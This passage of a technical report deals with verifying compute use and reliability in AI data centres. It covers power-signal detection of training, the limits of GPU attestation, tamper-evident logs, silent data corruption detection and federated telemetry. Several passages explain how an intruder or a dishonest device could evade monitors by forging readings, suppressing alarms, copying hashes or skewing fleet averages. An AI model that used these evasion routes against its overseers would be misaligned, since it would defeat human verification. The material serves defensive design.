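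*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests sealing such sensors in enclosures that reveal tampering and inspecting a random sample of them. Precise monitoring might require a sensor for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The operator also needs protection from the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals. A small computer beside the probe could reduce this risk by analysing the signal there and sending out only a verdict, but the operator would still have to trust that computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes simple, open designs that both sides can inspect.

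A power meter placed farther from the GPU would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates one that measures a whole data centre. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. The frequency drifts, partly because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so the paper uses a method that follows it as it changes.

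The simulated meter, taking at least two readings a second, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day for the whole site. But the main job in the simulation accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, so a small training run in a busy data centre would be much harder to detect. Other equipment whose power draw has a similar rhythm could also trigger an alarm.

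### What attestation adds

Attestation lets an outsider check some facts about a machine without trusting its operator. For an NVIDIA GPU, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The outsider sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The GPU collects measurements of its firmware and settings.
3. It signs the measurements and the nonce with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
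4. The outsider, or a service acting for them, checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

The nonce prevents an operator from passing off an old report as new. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's GPU security, the signing key also depends on the firmware measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains that the result lists the driver version and shows whether the measurements and the nonce match.

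The program that requests the report gets it through the driver and NVML, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. Ordinary readings take the same route, which makes them easy to forge, but the GPU signs the report's data before sending it. An intruder on the host can therefore block the report but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

However, attestation doesn't cover the readings a detector needs. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference values lists the firmware, hardware configuration, start-up and running states, and driver microcode among the things the GPU measures. The list doesn't include power, temperature or the monitoring program on the host. A GPU could therefore pass every check while malware on the host falsified its reported temperature.

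The program for NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service streams telemetry continuously, but the signed integrity checks run only daily or on request. The service offers these checks for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

Rahman and Tajdari describe what would make the readings trustworthy. The monitor would have to read the sensors through a path that the operator can't alter, such as protected firmware on the GPU. A hardware key would sign the readings together with a nonce. Secure boot, which allows only approved software to start, would protect the classifier.

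*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes moving the checking to a small separate processor, which would analyse the data beside the accelerator and release only a signed certificate with the result. An outsider could verify the certificate while the operational data stayed local. A sealed enclosure would protect the equipment from physical tampering. The processor could be simple enough for both sides to audit, which is hardly possible with a whole GPU. The researchers roughly estimate that manufacturers might take one to four years to add a built-in version to new accelerator designs. A version that plugs into existing machines would be quicker to introduce but easier to disconnect.

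Even a signed reading can be wrong, and a signed verdict may rest on a badly set threshold or a poisoned baseline. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology for protecting cloud customers' virtual machines, describes a measurement of software as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". An attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in approved software after it starts.

The signing key is also a weak point. The guide describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD server processors. An attacker with that secret could forge reports from the affected chips. AMD has since patched the flaw the researchers used to gain access.

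### Suppressed alarms and erased logs

An intruder who controls a device may simply block the alarm and delete the record of it, so an outside party needs at least a regular signed message. The message should contain a nonce or a running number, because otherwise an intruder could keep sending an old one. It can also protect the log. The device combines each new entry with a hash of everything before it:

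hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ means concatenation. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so an outsider who holds the latest hash can tell if someone has rewritten the log. AMD's processors use a similar chain to measure the software that a virtual machine starts with.

This needs little data. An AMD attestation report is about 1 kilobyte, so sending a report of that size every minute would take about 1.4 MB a day, roughly 1% of the 138 MB a day for a full stream of 20 NVML readings. The outsider would learn that the detector is still running and what it has concluded, but wouldn't receive the readings.

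The device should send alarms immediately and use its regular messages as a backup. Suppose an intruder triggers an alarm and gains full control ten seconds later. If the device reports only once a minute, there is a five-in-six chance that no message leaves during those ten seconds, and the intruder can then erase the record of the alarm.

Regular messages are worthless if an intruder can produce them. In AMD's system, the virtual machine can add 64 bytes to each report, and the hardware signs whatever it receives. Compromised software could therefore get a genuine signature on a message that all is well. To prevent this, the detector and its signing key have to be in separate hardware that the main system can't control, such as the processor that Petrie and Aarne propose.

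The main system could still block the messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that secure boot could stop an operator from deleting certificates or declining to create them, but certificates are no use to an outsider who never receives them. A broken network connection also stops messages, so not every gap is an attack. When the connection returns, the outsider can ask for the missing log entries and use the hashes to check that they are complete. If the device can't supply them, somebody has to inspect it.

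## Silent data corruption and the value of comparing machines

A correctly signed message can still be wrong if the chip that produced it miscalculates. Error-correcting codes protect most of the data in a server's memory and on its network, but arithmetic circuits usually have no equivalent protection. For instance, if ageing slows one path through a multiplier, the chip may read the result before the last bit has settled. It then stores the wrong number and keeps running, because nothing marks the number as wrong.

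### Why checking twice may not help

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case that began with files missing from a database. Engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one processor, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The software used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported a few such cores per several thousand machines in *Cores that don't count* (2021).

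Core 59 gave 0 every time, so repeating the calculation on that core would not have exposed the error. Many faults are less consistent. If a fault occurs with probability p on each run and always gives the same wrong value, a repeat exposes a wrong result with probability 1 − p, which is 99% for a fault that occurs once in a hundred runs.

Detecting such a fault requires a check on a different circuit, though not necessarily on a different machine. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance with one faulty execution unit. The unit's matrix circuits made mistakes, but its vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. Vector circuits are much slower at matrix arithmetic, so they couldn't check every calculation.

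### How often it happens

Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for ordinary bit flips, but doesn't say over what period. Training runs give clearer rates. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

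Lei and colleagues built a detector called AEGIS, which found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs. A single GPU would average one incident every 220 years, but the rate varies widely between chips because a few defective GPUs cause repeated errors and most GPUs cause none.

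Silent data corruption affects more than one make of chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the failures Meta had to resolve on its AMD MI350X GPUs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports sudden jumps in a model's loss that engineers traced to a single faulty GPU.

Testing new chips misses the many faults that develop later. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from another ByteDance project. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and about 40% appeared after roughly a year of use.

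### Damage to models

Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers from the attention layers were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. The corruption changed the gradients by at most 5.1% of their size. The loss stayed close to normal during pretraining, but the weights drifted from those of the healthy model. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the loss jumped on some faulty machines, and in some cases the corruption ruined the weights.

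Training loss is an unreliable sign of silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives to other words when it processes each word, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. At ByteDance, only three of AEGIS's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

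Even a visible failure can look like a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Six had sudden jumps in loss, at different steps, and the engineers suspected hardware only after some reruns had gone normally. In another case, a GPU miscounted the pieces of text going to different parts of a model, and the program crashed later at a line of code that was correct.

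There is much less evidence about inference. Meta warns that a faulty device can give wrong answers to thousands of users and bypass privacy rules, but gives no count of incidents. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, a conference talk, calls the effects on both training and inference "poorly understood".

The sensors described in earlier sections would probably miss these faults. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in performance counters, clock speeds, temperature limits or memory-error counts that would reveal the defect. ShadowScope's counters and NVML readings could therefore look normal while the GPU returned wrong numbers. An activation monitor such as TERMon is more likely to catch large errors. Meta uses a similar method for inference, recording the usual range of outputs for each neuron, but the overhead is high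 enough that Meta suggests checking only a sample. One of the GPUs at ByteDance typically made errors smaller than 0.001, which would probably be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

### Self-tests

The simplest local check is to run a calculation with a known answer. Meta's Fleetscanner does this when machines are down for maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A fault that starts at a random time can therefore corrupt results for an average of three to four weeks before the next test. Another Meta tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

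These tests miss most defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that the manufacturer's diagnostics caught 30% of them and a popular stress test caught 20%. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight faulty machines and caught two. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, so the sample excluded faults that were easier to detect.

Tests can miss a fault that affects only certain numbers. A GPU in Zheng and colleagues' study miscalculated only when its inputs fell within particular ranges. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so testing a single operation on all of them at a trillion a second would take about seven months. Tests can also miss intermittent faults. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

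### Repeating real work

Checking the real workload avoids guessing which inputs will cause an error, but doing everything twice doubles the computation. Training can be checked with less extra computation because many training programs already repeat some of their work. To save memory, they discard activations during the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. AEGIS reduces the original and recomputed activations to short fingerprints and compares them. This caught 12 of the 18 incidents.

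*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, extends the idea to every operation by also using idle GPU time, with an overhead of 3–14% on up to 32 H200 GPUs. Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of queries and keys and use a lighter check elsewhere, with an overhead of 1.65–6.76%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) recompute the latest training step only when a weight update looks harmful. Inference has no backward pass, so a device that only runs a model would incur the full overhead of any repeated calculation.

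These methods usually repeat the work on the same GPU, so they miss a fault that produces the same wrong result every time. Lei and colleagues report that none of their incidents recurred on every run, but their method may partly explain this, since comparing fingerprints couldn't have revealed an incident that did. Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that failed on every replay and others that failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

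### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum can catch an error without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose the device multiplies

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

to get

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Adding up the columns of A gives (4, 6). Multiplying this row by B gives the column sums that the product must have:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The columns of AB add up to 62 and 72, as required. If a fault changes 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 and the check fails. The same method gives required row sums of 41 and 93, but the second row now adds up to 101. The error must be in the second row and second column, and because both sums are 8 too high, the device can correct 58 to 50. Column sums alone would miss two errors that cancel within a column, such as +8 and −8, but the row sums would usually catch them.

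Unlike a simple repeat, this check can catch a fault that recurs every time, because the two sides of the comparison come from different calculations. It also needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. Adding up the columns of A takes n², multiplying the result by B takes 2n², and adding up the columns of the product takes another n². The extra share is

4n² / 2n³ = 2/n

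which is about 0.05% for n = 4,096. Lei and colleagues measured much more, an average of 1.6% with sums in one direction and 2.35% with both, though these figures include the fingerprint checks. Adding numbers up is quick, but the device has to read them from memory first, and AEGIS also copies some of them for later checking. In production, it checks only a sample of the multiplications, which lowers the total overhead to 0.86%.

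Rounding is a bigger obstacle. AI models often store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format in which values between 512 and 1,024 are four apart, so 701 becomes 700. Across thousands of entries, these errors can hide a real fault. GPUs usually add up products in a more precise 32-bit format and round only at the end, so AEGIS takes its sums before the rounding. In tests with injected errors, checksums taken after rounding detected errors as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. However, *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that manufacturers' closed software does most of the matrix multiplication in training, and an outside checking program can't modify it.

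When a checksum fails, AEGIS replays the suspicious operation while the GPU is waiting for other machines, and it reports a fault only if the replay confirms one. If the replay runs on the same GPU, AEGIS could miss a fault at this stage that produces the same wrong result both times.

### Comparing machines that do the same work

A second machine is unlikely to have the same defect, so it can expose a fault that recurs every time on the first. Zheng and colleagues use this in SDCHunter, which ByteDance runs when a training job crashes unexpectedly or its loss behaves strangely. It works as follows:

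1. The system returns to a recent checkpoint and divides the machines into two halves, which run the same model on the same data.
2. The model's layers are spread over several machines. Wherever one machine passes results to the next, the system calculates a hash of them.
3. It compares the hashes from the two halves. If they differ, a third set of machines repeats the work to show which half is wrong.
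4. Training resumes without the suspicious group, while a slower layer-by-layer comparison finds the faulty GPU.

The replay takes fewer than 100 training steps and adds less than 4% to their running time. Training resumes within an hour, and finding the faulty GPU takes less than another hour. When the researchers injected faults, SDCHunter detected 91% of them, after an average of three steps. Monitoring the loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps.

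SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in use. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected all the confirmed cases in their tests on real hardware, but confirmed cases exclude defective GPUs that nobody has identified. SDCHunter also starts only after a visible failure, and most of AEGIS's incidents caused none, so it might never have started for them. The two systems therefore work best together, with a local check to detect a problem and a comparison between machines to identify the defective GPU.

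Comparing hashes across machines requires every healthy machine to produce exactly the same bits. Rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so ByteDance fixes that order throughout training. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Otherwise, harmless differences can hide a fault. In one test, changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. Devices with different chips or software may round differently, which would make their hashes useless for comparison.

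Sending a hash keeps the results private, but the second machine still needs the same model and input. Sharing both is easy inside one company's cluster. A medical wearable would have to share the patient's data with another device or run a public test input, which might not contain the numbers that trigger the fault.

### What else a fleet can reveal

Operators of a fleet can also learn from rare faults. After Meta's engineers isolated the calculation that failed on core 59, 1.1⁵³, they added it to their regular tests and found more faulty machines. With only a single device, there would have been no reason to test that calculation. Once such a test is known, however, each device can run it locally.

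Comparing workers can also correct for a bad baseline. Xia and colleagues measure how much each layer changes the size of the numbers passing through it, and compare each worker with the median of the others. Suppose the values for four workers are 0.10, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.45. The median of the first three is 0.10, so the fourth is 0.35 above it. If the fourth worker was already faulty when its own baseline was set, 0.45 might look normal against that baseline.

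AEGIS similarly compares checksum errors across machines and warns when one is far larger than the rest. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six came over a month from one GPU whose fault existing tests couldn't reproduce. Another three came from different GPUs early in training, when the numbers are less stable, and were probably false alarms.

Ordinary telemetry is also easier to judge when compared with that of other machines. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Minder* that 70 °C may be normal for a GPU running at 1,800 MHz but suspicious at 1,350 MHz. Their system at ByteDance compares machines in the same training job every second and takes an average of 3.6 seconds to identify a faulty one. About 90% of the machines it flags are faulty. It finds only faults that change the readings, such as a slow PCIe link, so it would probably miss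 most silent corruption.

Comparing machines fails when they all have the same problem. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is believing*, note that operators often set up machines in batches, so one configuration mistake can affect a whole batch from the start. Their monitor compares a machine with its earlier behaviour during the same run, with less than 2% overhead. A design flaw in a chip would also be hard to find by comparing chips of the same model, because they would all produce the same wrong answer.

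### What to send instead of raw readings

A device can take part in a fleet without sending its full telemetry. The table compares four options.

| Data sent | What the server can do with it | What it may reveal | How a dishonest device can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Count faults and notice devices that report repeatedly | When and where something went wrong | Hide real alarms or send false ones |
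| Summary statistics | Compare devices and find unusual baselines | How busy a device is and roughly what it is doing | Invent values or exaggerate the number of readings |
| Hashes of results | Find any difference between identical calculations | Whether two devices computed the same thing | Copy the hash from a healthy device |
| Model updates | Build a shared detector | Details of the readings behind the update | Teach the shared detector to accept an attack |

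Devices that send only alarms reveal the least, but the server can't find anything they have missed. Summary statistics allow more comparison but can hide small faults. If one number in a million is wrong by 1,000, the average changes by only 0.001. Sending the maximum as well would help if the wrong number is unusually large. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues similarly criticize the overall loss and gradient size as noisy measures that dilute an error among millions of operations.

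Frequent summaries can also give away individual readings. If a device reports an average current of 0.87 amps after 99 readings and 0.871 after 100, the server can calculate that the latest reading was

100 × 0.871 − 99 × 0.87 = 0.97 amps

A device that sent one summary an hour would reveal much less, but the server would also learn of a problem later.

Federated learning is a way to train a shared detector without collecting the readings. Each device trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends the server its new weights or the changes to them. The server combines them, usually by a weighted average:

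w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from device k, nₖ is its number of readings and n is the total for all devices. The server sends the result back for another round. A device that has recorded only normal summer temperatures can then benefit from training done on other devices in winter.

The updates can still reveal private data. In a simple layer, the gradient for each weight is the neuron's error multiplied by an input, and the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant added to its total) is the error alone. If a device computes an update from one reading, and the bias gradient is 0.2 and a weight gradient is 0.07, anyone who sees both can divide 0.07 by 0.2 to recover the input, 0.35. Combining many readings in each update makes this harder but doesn't guarantee privacy.

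Devices can hide their individual updates from the server by adding random numbers that cancel in the total. For example, if one device adds 7 and another subtracts 7, the server can compute the correct sum but can't recover either original value. But this also prevents the server from detecting an absurd update from any one device.

A fleet average is easy to manipulate if the server weights each device by the number of readings it claims to have taken. Suppose 100 devices each report their average power from 1,000 readings. To raise the fleet average by 10 watts, one dishonest device would have to exaggerate its own figure by 1,000 watts, which would be obvious. But if that device claims 99,000 readings, it gets half the total weight and needs to exaggerate by only 20 watts. The server can limit this by giving every device the same weight or by using the median, though with a median it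 may also ignore an honest device in an unusually hot room.

A faulty device can distort the shared detector even if no one has tampered with it. Meta reports that machines training a model together exchange corrupted gradients as if they were correct, so an error on one machine affects them all. Federated learning could spread a corrupted update in the same way.
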